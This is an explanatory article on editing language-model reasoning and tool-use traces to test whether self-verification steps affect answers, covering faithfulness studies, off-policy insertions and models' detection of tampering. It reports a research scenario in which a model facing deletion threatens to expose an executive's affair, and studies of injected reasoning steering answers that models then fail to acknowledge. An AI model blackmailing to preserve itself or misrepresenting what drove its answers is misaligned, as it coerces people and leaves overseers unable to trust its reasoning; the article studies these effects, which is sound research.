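# Validity of Edits to Reasoning and Tool-Use Traces as Tests of Verification Steps

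## What does editing a reasoning trace test?

Trace editing tests what a language model's written reasoning contributes to its answers. Many current models write out their reasoning at length before they answer a question. Researchers change part of that reasoning, let the model answer, and compare the new answer with the original. If the answer changes, they usually conclude that the edited passage mattered, and if it stays the same, they conclude that the model didn't need the passage. Both conclusions can be wrong, sometimes because of the experiment rather than the model.

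Much of this work concerns passages in which a model seems to check itself. Readers tend to trust an answer more when they see "let me verify this" in the model's reasoning, and generating the extra text costs money. If the check has no influence on the answer, the added trust is misplaced and the money is wasted.

The *trace* is all the text a model produces between the question and the final answer, including any tool calls (such as requests to run code or search a database) and their outputs. A *verification step* is a part of the trace that appears to check an earlier result, in words or by a tool call. A passage counts as a verification step because of how it reads, whether or not it does anything. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) sorts the sentences of reasoning traces into eight types. Its "self checking" type corresponds to verification steps and includes sentences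 that verify earlier steps, check calculations or confirm a result again.

### A small example

Suppose a model is asked how many pencils a school has left after buying 17 boxes of 24 and throwing away 9 broken ones. Its trace runs as follows.

1. 17 × 24 = 408, so the school has 408 pencils.
2. Without the 9 broken ones, 408 − 9 = 399.
3. Let me check this in Python: `print(17*24 - 9 == 399)`
4. `True`
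5. The check agrees, so the answer is 399.

The model wrote every line except the fourth. A Python interpreter ran the code in line 3, and the surrounding software pasted the output into the trace before the model went on. *R1-Code-Interpreter* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes models trained to work this way. In its example, a block-stacking puzzle, the model finds a sequence of moves with one program and then writes a second to test whether the moves are valid. The share of answers with these code-based checks grew substantially during training.

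The model would not write the same five lines every time. At each token it gives every candidate a score, and the software draws one at random, favouring high scores. It draws a candidate with score z with probability proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the *sampling temperature*. Near T = 0 it nearly always draws the top candidate, and at higher temperatures it draws unlikely candidates more often. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, notes that the output of hosted models still varies at temperature 0, because of floating-point rounding and because results depend on how many requests a server processes together.

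A *rollout* is one continuation from a given point in a trace to a final answer. Since a single rollout may be unrepresentative, researchers collect many. Bogdan and colleagues drew 100 rollouts at each sentence of a trace, at temperature 0.6, on mathematics problems that their model solved between 25 and 75 per cent of the time.

### Kinds of edit

An *edit* is a deliberate change to a trace, made to observe its effect. Applied to the pencil problem, the main kinds look like this:

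| Edit | What happens to the pencil trace |
|---|---|
| Truncation | Lines 1 and 2 stay, and the rest goes |
| Deletion | Lines 3 and 4 go, with the words in line 5 that refer to them |
| Corruption | 408 in line 1 becomes 418 |
| Insertion | A handwritten sentence, "That looks too high", follows line 2 |
| Splice | A checking sentence from some other trace takes the place of line 3 |
| Paraphrase | Line 2 becomes "Taking 9 from 408 leaves 399" |
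| Replaced tool output | `True` in line 4 becomes `False` |

The researcher must also decide what happens to the text after the edit. Each choice makes a different experiment and can give a different result. After changing `True` to `False`, the researcher can keep line 5, so that "The check agrees" follows a failed check. The researcher can instead let the model write a new continuation, in which it may well redo the multiplication. A third option is to make the model answer immediately after `False`.

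Recent studies often regenerate the text that follows an edit. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) describes replacing a step with a corrupted one and regenerating the rest so that later reasoning can adapt, and contrasts this with simple deletion. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) applies the same idea to tool output by deleting one document from an agent's search results and rerunning the agent from that step, with everything before it unchanged.

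### The two tests of Lanham and colleagues

Current practice owes much to *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic. The researchers tested whether a model's written reasoning leads to its answer or follows a conclusion that was already fixed (post-hoc reasoning). They gave a 175-billion-parameter assistant model eight sets of multiple-choice questions and sampled 100 traces per question at temperature 0.8, with traces averaging four sentences. To get an answer, they appended a request for the single most likely option and recorded the probability the model gave each choice.

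Their first test, *early answering*, cuts the trace short. The researchers supplied none of it, then the first sentence, then the first two, and so on, and asked for an answer each time. The model writes no further reasoning after the cut. (Whether such an answer reflects what the model would have concluded by itself is a separate problem.)

In the second test, *adding mistakes*, the model does regenerate its reasoning after the edit. Lanham and colleagues had another model rewrite one sentence of the trace so that it contained an error. They kept the trace up to that point, inserted the faulty sentence, discarded everything after it, and had the original model continue reasoning before answering. In one example, they changed 24 per cent to 20 per cent. The model carried the error through to a result of 6 per cent, which was not among the options, and picked 4.67 per cent. The correct option,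 7.2 per cent, was slightly closer to 6, so the change of answer depended partly on the available options as well as on the error.

Lanham and colleagues condensed each test into an *area over the curve*. The curve shows, for every cutting point, the percentage of answers that match the answer from the complete trace. The score is the area between that curve and the line at 100 per cent. It is 0 for a model that gives the same answer wherever the trace stops, and high for a model that needs its full trace. Lanham and colleagues averaged the areas over traces of different lengths, weighted by how common each length was. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) reused both tests and approximated the area for truncation with a trapezoidal sum.

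In a made-up example, the pencil trace has three steps (multiply, subtract, check), and the model answers 399 in 30 per cent of runs with no trace, 60 per cent after the multiplication, 100 per cent after the subtraction and 100 per cent after the check. The shortfalls are 70, 40, 0 and 0 percentage points. With three equal intervals, the area is (55 + 20 + 0)/3 = 25, or 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

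The real scores for early answering ran from 0.02 on easy science questions to 0.44 on algebra word problems. The scores for adding mistakes ran from 0.07 to 0.52 and were higher than the early-answering scores on all eight tasks. The gap may come partly from the mistakes and partly from the fresh sampling after them, but the scores alone don't show how much each contributes. Lanham and colleagues also acknowledged that they had no independent view of the model's internal reasoning, so they could not check their tests against it.

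They were studying whole traces, not checks. In the made-up case, the curve is flat across the check, so the check contributes nothing to the 25. This would be true no matter how good the check was, because the answer was already right when the check began.

### Having a check and responding to its result

A researcher can delete the check in lines 3 and 4 to test whether the answer would differ if the model had never run it. To test whether the answer depends on the check's result, the researcher has to leave the check in place and change its output to `False`.

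Deleting a check that confirmed a correct answer should change very little, even if the check works perfectly. Let p be the share of answers that are wrong before the check, d the share of those errors that the check detects, and r the share of detected errors that the model repairs. Ignoring false alarms, removing the check lowers accuracy by p × d × r.

Both d and r have been measured in one setting. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) followed ten agents that solve tasks through a command line. It scored each agent's first complete solution with the official evaluator and compared the score with the outcome of the agent's own checks. The checks exposed 61.43 per cent of the wrong solutions (d), and the agents repaired 49.36 per cent of the errors exposed (r). If a model with those rates is right nine times in ten before it checks, deleting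 the check changes about 3 answers in 100. If the check and repair were flawless, deletion would change 10. In a sample restricted to traces that were already right before the check, it would change none.

The share of checks that have an error to correct varies a good deal between tasks. In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 label the rechecks in traces on four mathematics benchmarks and found that roughly 85 to 95 per cent only confirmed earlier work. On the harder command-line tasks, accuracy rose by an average of 25.4 percentage points between the first complete solution and the last. Deleting the checks would therefore look harmless on the mathematics benchmarks but might appear to lower accuracy on the command-line tasks, even if the models used their checks equally well on both.

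Luo and colleagues' figures also show that running a check does not ensure a successful repair. The agents ran some check on 99.53 per cent of their complete solutions, but their rates of successful repair ranged from 23.65 to 75.68 per cent and closely tracked final accuracy across the ten agents.

To learn whether a check works, then, an experimenter needs a case in which it has something to catch. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, build such cases by shifting numbers at random in the text before a step. They estimate the effect of a step twice:

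- necessity = Pr(original answer | earlier text intact, step intact) − Pr(original answer | earlier text intact, step corrupted)
- sufficiency = the same difference, with the earlier text corrupted in both terms

A sound check of a correct result should score near zero on the first and high on the second. Zhao and colleagues show one case in which the model follows a correct self-check and recovers from the corrupted numbers, and another in which the trace contains an equally correct self-check but the model still gives the wrong answer. They get these answers by cueing the model to finish immediately, so the test doesn't show what the model might have done with the check if it had continued reasoning.

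When an edit changes the check's output from `True` to `False`, a model may respond sensibly by recomputing 17 × 24 − 9, getting 399 again and keeping its answer. The recomputation appears only in the text written after the edit, so an experiment that scores only final answers can't distinguish this model from one that ignored the output.

### Total and direct effects

A check can influence the answer by two routes. The model may draw on the check's output when it produces the answer, or the output may change what the model writes next, and that new text may change the answer. Let c be the output in line 4 and r the text that follows it. Write Y(c, r) for the chance that the model then answers 399, and R(c) for the text the model writes after seeing c. Averaging over many rollouts:

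- total effect = Y(`False`, R(`False`)) − Y(`True`, R(`True`))
- direct effect = Y(`False`, R(`True`)) − Y(`True`, R(`True`))

The total effect of an edit is the change in the output when the model continues freely from the edit, while the direct effect is the change when the later text is kept as it was. Suppose the model answers 399 in 99 per cent of unedited cases, in 70 per cent when it continues freely from `False`, and in 97 per cent when `False` is followed by the original line 5. The total effect is −29 points and the direct effect is −2, so 27 of the 29 points come from changes in what the model writes after the edit.

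The concepts come from the statistics of causal mediation. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, explains them for agents and credits Robins and Greenland, and then Judea Pearl. Other papers use the same terms for a different cause. *Making Reasoning Matter* (2024) varies the question and treats the reasoning as the route by which the question affects the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) does the same with a hint in the prompt. A "direct effect" in those papers bypasses the whole trace, so their numbers can't be read as answers to the question about line 4.

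The adding-mistakes test regenerates the text after the mistake, so it aims to measure a total effect. Early answering measures neither a total nor a direct effect, because it removes the check along with everything after it. Bogdan and colleagues treat resampling from a sentence as a measure of its total effect. They try to isolate direct effects between sentences by blocking the model's attention to one sentence while it processes the others.

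A direct effect depends on text that may no longer make sense, since few models would write "The check agrees" under `False`. A total effect includes all the randomness of the new continuation. Shah points out that redrawing an early, irrelevant step also redraws every later one, so the irrelevant step seems to matter. Mahale shows this in a toy chain of four steps, two of which have no connection to the outcome. Compared with the single run that actually occurred, the earlier of those two had a total effect of −0.50, the same as the decisive step. Using fresh rollouts on both sides of the comparison, as in the formulas above, removes this artefact.

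A total effect of zero also does not prove that a step has no influence on the outcome. In Mahale's chain, the outcome is the average of the decisive step's value and the value of a later step, which normally copies the decisive step but reverses it about one time in ten. When it reverses, a change in the decisive step causes an equal and opposite change in the later step. The total effect is then zero, although the direct effect has a size of 0.25. Further rollouts under the same random draws would not reveal the direct effect.

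### Why an answer flips, and why it does not

An *answer flip* is a final answer that differs from that of the comparison run. If the pencil answer is no longer 399 after the change to `False`, the model may have relied on the check. It may also have sampled a different continuation by chance, or reacted to something odd in the altered text.

A non-flip has more possible explanations. The model may ignore the check. The check may have confirmed an answer that was already secure. The answer may be recoverable from other lines, as 399 is from line 2. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports negative results from edits to single steps and attributes them to this redundancy. The model may also notice the edit and work around it, or run the deleted check again a few lines later.

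Researchers nonetheless tend to treat an unchanging answer as a sign that the reasoning steps do nothing. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) examined 314 instances with steps classed as confabulated and found that the committed answer never changed during those steps. The paper interprets this as a sign of vacuous continuation rather than active checking. If one check in ten normally corrects something, 314 cases without a revision are evidence for that interpretation, but the evidence is much weaker if the rule used to select the steps favoured passages where the answer had already settled.

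Several features of the experiment itself can produce a misleading flip or a misleading non-flip:

- The edited text may be *off-policy*, meaning text the model would not plausibly have written at that point, and Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, found that such insertions had smaller and less stable effects than sentences the model had produced itself.
- A prompt that forces an immediate answer may elicit something other than what the model would have concluded if left to finish.
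- The trace may still contain the answer, or the edit may plant a new one; in *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026), swapping the answer string in a trace broke 40 to 64 per cent of answers, and deleting a supporting step broke 5 to 16 per cent.
- The software that extracts the final answer may misread it, for instance by picking up a number from the middle of the trace.
- Some answers change between runs when nobody has edited anything, and the share that do so, the *base flip rate*, sets the level that an edit has to exceed.
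- Any edit of the same length and position might have disturbed the answer just as much, in which case the flip has nothing to do with checking.
- A replaced tool output may contradict the files or program state that the tool left behind, so that the model's next call exposes the edit.

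## Does an edited trace still show how the model normally reasons?

An edited trace contains text that the model did not generate. If the model handles that text differently from its own, the experiment measures a reaction to inserted text, and the result may not apply to ordinary use.

Macar and colleagues define *on-policy* text, the opposite of off-policy text, as text that the model could plausibly have produced from what came before. (In machine learning, a "policy" is the rule by which a system picks its next action, which for a language model is its next token.) A sentence that the model wrote in one trace can be off-policy in another, because it may make no sense there. Plausibility comes in degrees, and the definition sets no threshold.

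### How edits depart from the model's own text

*Surprisal* gives a rough measure of how far an edit departs from what the model would normally write. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave a token just before it appeared. A token with a probability of 0.5 has a surprisal of 0.69, and one with a probability of 0.001 has a surprisal of 6.9. Most tokens in text the model samples have low surprisal, but a sentence written by a researcher usually contains several with high surprisal.

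Truncation adds no text that the model didn't write. If a researcher cuts the pencil trace after line 2 and lets the model continue, the result is an ordinary rollout. The trace departs from the model's normal reasoning only when the researcher adds words after the cut to get an immediate answer.

Deletion also leaves only the model's own words, but it joins lines the model would not have put together. With lines 3 and 4 gone, "The check agrees" refers to a check that is not in the trace. A corrupted line is off-policy because few current models would write 17 × 24 = 418. If the researcher keeps line 2, the trace also contradicts itself, because it then subtracts 9 from 408, a number that no longer appears above. Discarding everything after the error, as Lanham and colleagues did, removes the contradiction but leaves the implausible product.

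With a splice, the sentence may read perfectly well and still be in the wrong place, such as "Let me check the units" in a problem that has only pencils. (For a replaced tool output the question is what the tool could have returned, since the model doesn't write that text anyway.)

To see what this does to a measurement, suppose a researcher wants to know how the answer depends on the model doubting its result after line 2. Let h be the prefix, let D be all the sentences that express doubt, and let A(s) be the share of rollouts that end in 399 when sentence s follows h. The researcher is after an average over the doubts that the model itself would express:

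average after the model's own doubts = Σ P(s | h, D) × A(s), summed over all s in D

Here P(s | h, D) is the probability that the model writes s, given that it writes some doubt at this point. In an invented example, four out of five of the model's doubts concern the multiplication, and it still answers 399 in 99 per cent of rollouts after them. The other fifth concern whether broken pencils count as thrown away, and it answers 399 in 70 per cent of rollouts after those. Averaged over all its doubts, the model answers 399 in 0.8 × 99 + 0.2 × 70 = 93.2 per cent of rollouts.

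A handwritten "That looks too high" gives A(s) for only one sentence, and its weight in the sum may be close to zero. If the model ignores the sentence, the researcher measures 99 per cent and underestimates the effect of the model's own doubts. If the sentence sends the model looking for an error that isn't there, the researcher might measure 60 per cent and overestimate that effect. A single measurement doesn't show which has happened.

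### Four reactions to foreign text

A model can ignore inserted text, correct it openly ("Wait, 17 × 24 is 408"), or solve the problem again without comment. In all three cases the final answer stays the same, so the edited step looks unimportant.

The fourth possibility is that the model follows the inserted text more closely than it would follow a sentence of its own. One plausible reason is that a model's own doubts tend to appear where something is doubtful. In the traces it learned from, a sentence such as "That looks too high" often came just before somebody found a mistake. When a researcher inserts that sentence after a correct result, the model may continue the pattern and report a mistake that isn't there. The edit does change the model's conclusion, but the model would rarely have written that sentence after a correct result by itself.

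The bias from off-policy text can therefore run in either direction, and published experiments contain examples of both.

### Handwritten sentences against resampled ones

Macar and colleagues made the most direct comparison, using a scenario in which a model plays an email assistant at a fictional company. The model learns from the emails that the company will delete it at 5 p.m. and that the executive in charge is having an affair. In some traces, it decides to threaten the executive with exposure. They also used a second scenario, about whistleblowing.

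The researchers tried to talk the model out of this by inserting single sentences into its trace. The sentences expressed one of six things: an alternative, a consequence, doubt, an ethical concern, a pause or a question about the approach. They came from four sources:

- the researchers wrote them by hand
- other models had written them in their own traces
- the same model had written them in a different run
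- the same model wrote them on the spot, after the same prefix

For the last of these, the researchers sampled candidate sentences at the insertion point and kept those whose meaning was close to the target, judged by comparing embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a sentence's meaning). They inserted the sentences at the five most influential positions in each trace, and found a similar pattern at random positions.

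The first three kinds mostly had almost no effect on how often the model ended in blackmail or whistleblowing. The resampled sentences had much larger effects, and for some targets they eliminated the behaviour. These results suggest that a researcher who used only handwritten sentences would have concluded that doubt and ethical reflection in the trace hardly matter to the decision.

Macar and colleagues also classified the model's immediate response to each inserted sentence by comparing the 128 characters before it with the 128 after. The model could continue as before ("no effect"), refer to the sentence but keep its plan, or change its plan. They repeated this on mathematics problems.

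| Source of sentence | No effect: blackmail | No effect: whistleblowing | No effect: mathematics | Plan shift: blackmail | Plan shift: whistleblowing | Plan shift: mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 14.0% | 9.2% | 64.7% | 78.5% | 64.7% |
| Other model | 26.1% | 25.7% | 24.2% | 64.2% | 70.5% | 49.9% |
| Same model, other run | 27.6% | 17.8% | 22.5% | 62.0% | 77.8% | 48.6% |
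| Resampled in place | 11.4% | 7.1% | 32.3% | 67.4% | 87.4% | 55.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, the model ignored 24.5 per cent of handwritten sentences and 11.4 per cent of resampled ones. Most of this difference came from sentences that the model mentioned without changing course, which were 10.7 per cent of handwritten sentences and 21.1 per cent of resampled ones. The rate of plan shifts rose only from 64.7 to 67.4 per cent. The local labels therefore don't account for the much larger gap in final behaviour, which must come from later in the trace or from changes that the labels are too coarse to capture.

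The table also has no row for traces without an insertion. A model weighing several plans will often move from one to the next anyway, so some of the "plan shifts" might have happened without the insertion. In the published examples, one resampled sentence ("However, that's speculative") appears twice after the same prefix, once as an example of no effect and once as a plan shift.

In mathematics the order reverses. The model ignored 9.2 per cent of handwritten sentences but 32.3 per cent of resampled ones. However, resampled sentences still had a larger local effect, scoring 3.84 on a scale from 0 to 5 against 3.49 for handwritten ones, so the two measures disagree. Macar and colleagues suggest that corrections in mathematics depend less on context than strategic reasoning does. That seems reasonable, since "check the multiplication" can make sense almost anywhere in a calculation.

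Much of the research on verification steps uses mathematics problems, so the reversal found in mathematics matters more here than the headline result. The mathematics figures suggest that a handwritten remark can have a larger immediate effect than one the model wrote itself. The blackmail figures are therefore not a sound basis for assuming that handwritten checks in a mathematical trace have half their true effect.

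### Were the sentences equally strong?

The comparison shows an effect of a sentence's origin only if the sentences were otherwise equally strong. Macar and colleagues filtered the resampled candidates for the right kind of meaning, but they don't report testing whether the four groups were equally strong, and their examples suggest the groups weren't.

In the example, one handwritten expression of doubt, "Actually, I'm not sure about this", follows a sentence reporting what the security director's email says about a passcode. The report is accurate, so there is little to doubt, and the model carries on. The resampled expression of doubt, "However, that's speculative", follows a guess that a third person might have got hold of the passcode. It identifies a weak point in the plan and why it is weak. Under "pause", the resampled example appears to be "Alternatively, suggest a delay to reassess",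 which proposes an action, while the handwritten one only calls for more careful thought.

A resampled sentence tends to be more specific than a handwritten one because the model generated it from that exact prefix. The doubts a model normally writes are also specific, so a generic sentence is arguably a poor substitute for them. Handwritten sentences may therefore have a small effect mainly because they are generic, rather than because the model processes them differently from its own text. A person who read the trace carefully and wrote an equally specific objection might have got the same result as resampling.

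In the blackmail scenario, sentences taken from the same model's other runs did about as badly as handwritten ones, even though they were in the model's own style. This is some evidence that the main problem is poor fit with the context rather than unfamiliar wording. In a second test, an automated agent wrote the sentences to insert with access to the model's token probabilities. These sentences still had less effect than resampled ones. Macar and colleagues take this as a sign that matching the model's distribution matters more than the probability of individual tokens, but it could equally mean that likely sentences are often bland.

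In slides from March 2026, Macar and colleagues attribute the weak effect of off-policy text to error correction, in which the model treats the text as "not me" or "not relevant" and ignores or overwrites it. The researcher should imitate the model's style if the problem is "not me", and write sentences that respond to the trace if it is "not relevant". An experiment could separate the two explanations by rewriting each resampled sentence in someone else's style without changing its content.

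### Injected reasoning that does move answers

Other experiments insert text that the model clearly would not have written itself, and find very large effects. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century. Each of the 50 questions had an item that the models almost always named, such as Einstein. The researchers then started the model's reasoning with an instruction to leave that item out, and collected 100 answers per question.

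Without the inserted sentence, the expected item appeared in more than 99 per cent of answers. With it, the rate fell to between 7 and 44 per cent, depending on the model and the wording. One version of the sentence gave a mild reason to leave the item out, for instance that propagandists had misused Einstein's name. The other said that the model must avoid Einstein because he was human and it hated humans. These models would be much less likely to write the hateful version themselves, yet it had the stronger effect on DeepSeek-R1, which kept the expected item in 26.4 per cent of answers after the hateful reason and 43.6 per cent after the mild one. An edit that is less like the model's own text therefore does not always have a weaker effect.

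These questions have no correct answer, so nothing else in the model's reasoning conflicts with the injected sentence. The sentence also directly orders the model to omit a named item. If the model leaves out Einstein after reading "NO Einstein", that shows it follows text in its trace, but not whether a passing remark of its own would have influenced its answer in the same way.

*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models on inserted arguments that conflicted with their unedited reasoning. OpenAI's o3 wrote a flawed argument for a specific wrong conclusion on each of 7,186 problems, in fields ranging from mathematics and code to law. The researchers placed the argument at the start of each model's reasoning and let the model continue. They kept only the cases in which the model's unedited reasoning had reached a different position from the argument's.

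An item passes this test if it meets two conditions. First, in both the edited and the unedited run, the answer must be consistent with the reasoning, and the model must explain what was wrong whenever it changes position. Second, the planted argument must have changed the position taken in the reasoning or in the answer. Overall, 50.27 per cent of items passed, but this is not a flip rate, because an item must meet both conditions. A model that spots the error in the planted argument, explains it and returns to its original answer fails because its final position is unchanged, even though a study of verification should count that as a success.

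Most failures came from incoherence after the planted argument, and a lack of any influence was a secondary cause. OpenAI's gpt-oss models and Magistral-Small often departed from the argument as soon as their own text began, overwriting it without identifying the flaw. The Qwen and DeepSeek-R1 models more often became inconsistent later, between their new reasoning and the explanation or answer. Some of them changed only the answer, which Han and colleagues call silent correction. Pass rates were lowest in code generation (24.18 per cent) and mathematics (28.06 per cent) and highest in legal questions (70.17 per cent). The researchers attribute the low rates to the fact that a single local error in a calculation must be fixed for the solution to work, which encourages silent correction. A researcher who plants an error in a mathematical trace and sees the original answer come back may be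 seeing one of these corrections.

Inserted text can also distract a model without arguing for anything. In *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, Li and Goyal (2026) used problems that all 15 of their open-weight models solved in eight out of eight attempts. Partway through a model's reasoning, they inserted the first fifth of its own reasoning about an unrelated question, for example a carbon-dating problem while it was solving an equation. The models then continued and, on average, got the right answer in 74.9 per cent of mathematics attempts and 59.1 per cent of coding attempts.

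Individual models varied widely around the averages. In mathematics, LIMO-32B recovered 29.3 per cent of the time and the small Qwen3-1.7B 98.4 per cent. AM-Thinking-32B, the strongest model on ordinary mathematics benchmarks, recovered only 33.4 per cent of the time. Irrelevant text thus caused losses of up to 70 points. A researcher who replaces a verification step with a passage from another trace and sees accuracy fall could be measuring only this disruption. The passages here were much longer than a sentence, however, so a one-line splice may well do less damage.

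Li and Goyal also tried the opposite, giving models the opening of a stronger model's correct solution to problems that those models had solved at most once in eight attempts. On the mathematics problems shared across models, none of the ten models tested this way got more than 9.2 per cent right. Useful text from elsewhere can have almost no effect, so seeing no improvement after inserting an expertly written check doesn't show that checks don't help.

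Models seem most likely to continue from foreign text without correcting it when the text looks ordinary. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues collected traces that a model wrote after seeing a misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion that the answer was B, but that never mentioned the hint. They then gave the model the same question without the hint, followed by the first few sentences of such a trace, and repeated this with more and more of the trace. The longer the transplanted part, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the rise was usually gradual. The model would have been less likely to write these sentences without the hint, but each was plausible enough that it did not abandon the reasoning.

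So a vague doubt in the middle of a settled plan has little effect, while an explicit instruction or a worked argument at the very start has a large one. The experiments differ in position, length, explicitness and the presence of a correct answer, so comparing them can't show which of these differences explains the gap. They do rule out a general correction factor that would convert an effect measured with off-policy text into the on-policy effect.

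### Do models notice the edit?

Some of these reactions could occur because the model recognises that someone has tampered with its text. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* using *prefills*, text that a researcher places in the model's turn and that the model must continue as its own.

They asked models trivial questions of taste, such as whether they preferred indie games or blockbusters, and kept only the questions that a model answered the same way in all seven phrasings. They then started the model's reply with a passage leaning towards the option it did not prefer, stopped the passage in mid-sentence and let the model continue. (They also tried passages that agreed with its preference, prefilled openings of the final answer, and invented earlier replies.) They measured two things:

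- *Resistance* is the share of cases in which the model's final position departs from the one the planted text was leading to.
- *Detection* is whether the model, asked afterwards if any of its earlier text was inserted, answers "not me" rather than "me". It has to answer at once, without reasoning.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest detection score with planted reasoning, a *balanced accuracy* of 67.6 per cent. This measure averages the share of edited cases that the model flags and the share of unedited cases that it correctly leaves alone, so guessing gives 50 per cent. Opus 4.5 never flagged unedited text, so it caught about 35 per cent of the edits. Its resistance rate was 48.6 per cent, so it returned to its own preference more often than it flagged the planted reasoning.

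Combining these totals with the overlaps that Wang and colleagues report gives approximately the following picture for every 100 planted pieces of reasoning.

| | Departed from the planted position | Went along with the planted text |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged the text as "not me" | 24 | 11 |
| Claimed the text as its own | 25 | 40 |

Discarding every run in which the model flagged the edit would remove 35 of the 100 runs, including 11 in which the model followed the edit anyway. In 25 of the remaining 65 runs, the model still went back to its own view. Across all models and conditions, the correlation between detection and resistance was only 0.08.

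Flagging and resistance also respond to different features of the text. When Wang and colleagues had another model rewrite the planted passage in its own style, keeping the arguments, the odds that Opus 4.5 would flag it rose almost fivefold, but its resistance hardly changed. Resistance depended on the direction of the argument, and the odds of it were about 32 times higher when the text argued against Opus 4.5's preference than when it argued in favour.

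This suggests that much of the resistance comes from a stable preference that the model returns to, as it might after a stray thought of its own, rather than from detecting the edit. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate these two causes without access to the model's internals. Similarly, in the pencil problem, a model that arrives at 399 by every route it tries would keep that answer after an inserted doubt, even if the doubt didn't look suspicious.

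### Why two studies of detection disagree

Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, got less impressive results. They tested four open-weight reasoning models on exam-style questions and edited half of the traces. The edits ranged from paraphrasing one step to replacing the whole trace with another model's. The system prompt warned the models that their reasoning might have been changed.

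Even with the warning, detection was usually only a little better than guessing, and often not significantly better. When the researchers cut off the second half of a trace, most accuracy scores on two of the three question sets were not significantly better than guessing. In early trials without the warning, detection was no better than guessing, and the researchers dropped that condition.

The models were told that one step had been changed, and how, and had to say which one. They found a deleted or paraphrased step in only a few per cent of cases, but an irrelevant inserted step in 42.5 to 89.5 per cent. In a related test of whether models could tell that a trace had been edited, accuracy dropped well below chance when the inserted step was on topic but did not follow from the argument. The models seem to pick out sentences that are strange in themselves. They also detected edits in other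 models' traces about as well as in their own, which supports this interpretation.

The two studies disagree less than their headlines suggest. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the open-weight models and Gemini 2.5 Flash almost never flagged a planted passage. The high scores came mainly from Anthropic's models, which Napa and colleagues did not test. Because half the traces in the second study contained an edit, its plain accuracy figures have the same 50 per cent baseline as balanced accuracy.

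Other differences make a direct comparison of the numbers unsafe:

- The edited text in one study was a short argument for the wrong preference, and in the other it was a trace for a graduate-level or olympiad-style question, sometimes with a single paraphrased step.
- Wang and colleagues asked about tampering in a later turn, after the model had finished. Napa and colleagues warned the model beforehand and wanted the verdict either in the final output or during the reasoning itself, where accuracy was in most cases similar or lower.
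- The wording of the question matters a good deal. With the most effective prompting that Wang and colleagues tried, Opus 4.5 caught 95 per cent of the planted reasoning. Warning models in advance raised detection and resistance, but it also made them flag text that nobody had touched.

That last effect is a reason not to add a warning to an editing experiment as a safeguard, because the warning changes how the model treats its trace.

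In most editing experiments, researchers don't ask the model about tampering, so how often it mentions an edit unprompted matters more than whether it can detect one. Wang and colleagues tested this in ordinary conversations where they had replaced one of the assistant's turns. Claude Opus 4.6 could tell replaced turns from originals fairly well when asked. When the models just continued the conversation, they almost never commented on the replacement, and only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever did.

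An edit can disturb a model even when the model does not mention it. Cetoli (2026), in *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, replaced the word "the" with a random noun, such as "scarf", every time one of 19 open-weight models wrote it in an answer. In all 19 models the average surprisal rose over the next eight tokens, and between 62 and 97 per cent of replies became incoherent, repetitive or fixated on the odd word. Fewer than 0.1 per cent of replies stated that a word had been substituted, and some blamed a typo or the user's question instead. gpt-oss-20B had the largest rise in surprisal but remarked on the odd word in 13 per cent of replies, while Qwen2.5-14B, with a rise a third as large, remarked on it in 46 per cent. These edits were to the answer rather than the reasoning, and were far cruder than most trace edits, but they show that asking a model whether it noticed anything is a poor way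 to find out whether an edit disturbed it. Hao and colleagues found something similar with the injected sentences about Einstein. When they asked why the item was missing, the models acknowledged the hateful reason in fewer than 10 per cent of replies overall.

### Clues that have nothing to do with reasoning

When a model detects an edit, the clue may be an unintended artifact of the software. Wang and colleagues found that Inspect, a widely used framework for testing models, inserted formatting tags when it reloaded saved messages from GPT-5.2. A researcher could see these tags only in the raw request to the model. Opus 4.5 cited them as evidence about who had written the messages, and removing them changed its verdicts substantially. Some models also tended to claim successful software-repair transcripts as their own and deny writing failed ones.

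A researcher who edits a trace could introduce similar clues through an extra space, a missing line break or a changed end-of-line character. Because these would appear in every edited trace and no original, they would produce a difference even if the edit itself had no effect. To check for this, the researcher can put some original traces through the whole editing procedure without changing a word. If answers after this sham edit differ from ordinary resampled answers, the procedure is at fault. Comparing the raw input character by character would catch the same problem with less computation.

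### Models whose reasoning researchers cannot edit

The models most likely to recognise an edit are also the hardest to test. Napa and colleagues report that the interfaces of proprietary frontier models do not let users prefill the reasoning. Han and colleagues describe a provider signing the model's output and checking the signature, so that altered reasoning fails the check. Prefilling the visible reply is often unavailable too. Wang and colleagues tried 75 combinations of model and provider, and only 23 reliably continued a half-finished sentence in the model's turn.

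Researchers have worked around this in two ways, and each changes what the experiment measures. Wang and colleagues turned off the built-in reasoning of closed models and wrote the planted reasoning in the visible reply, inside thinking tags. They note that this is not equivalent to the hidden reasoning. The 67.6 per cent for Opus 4.5 comes from this setup, so it may not show how the model would treat an edit to its actual reasoning.

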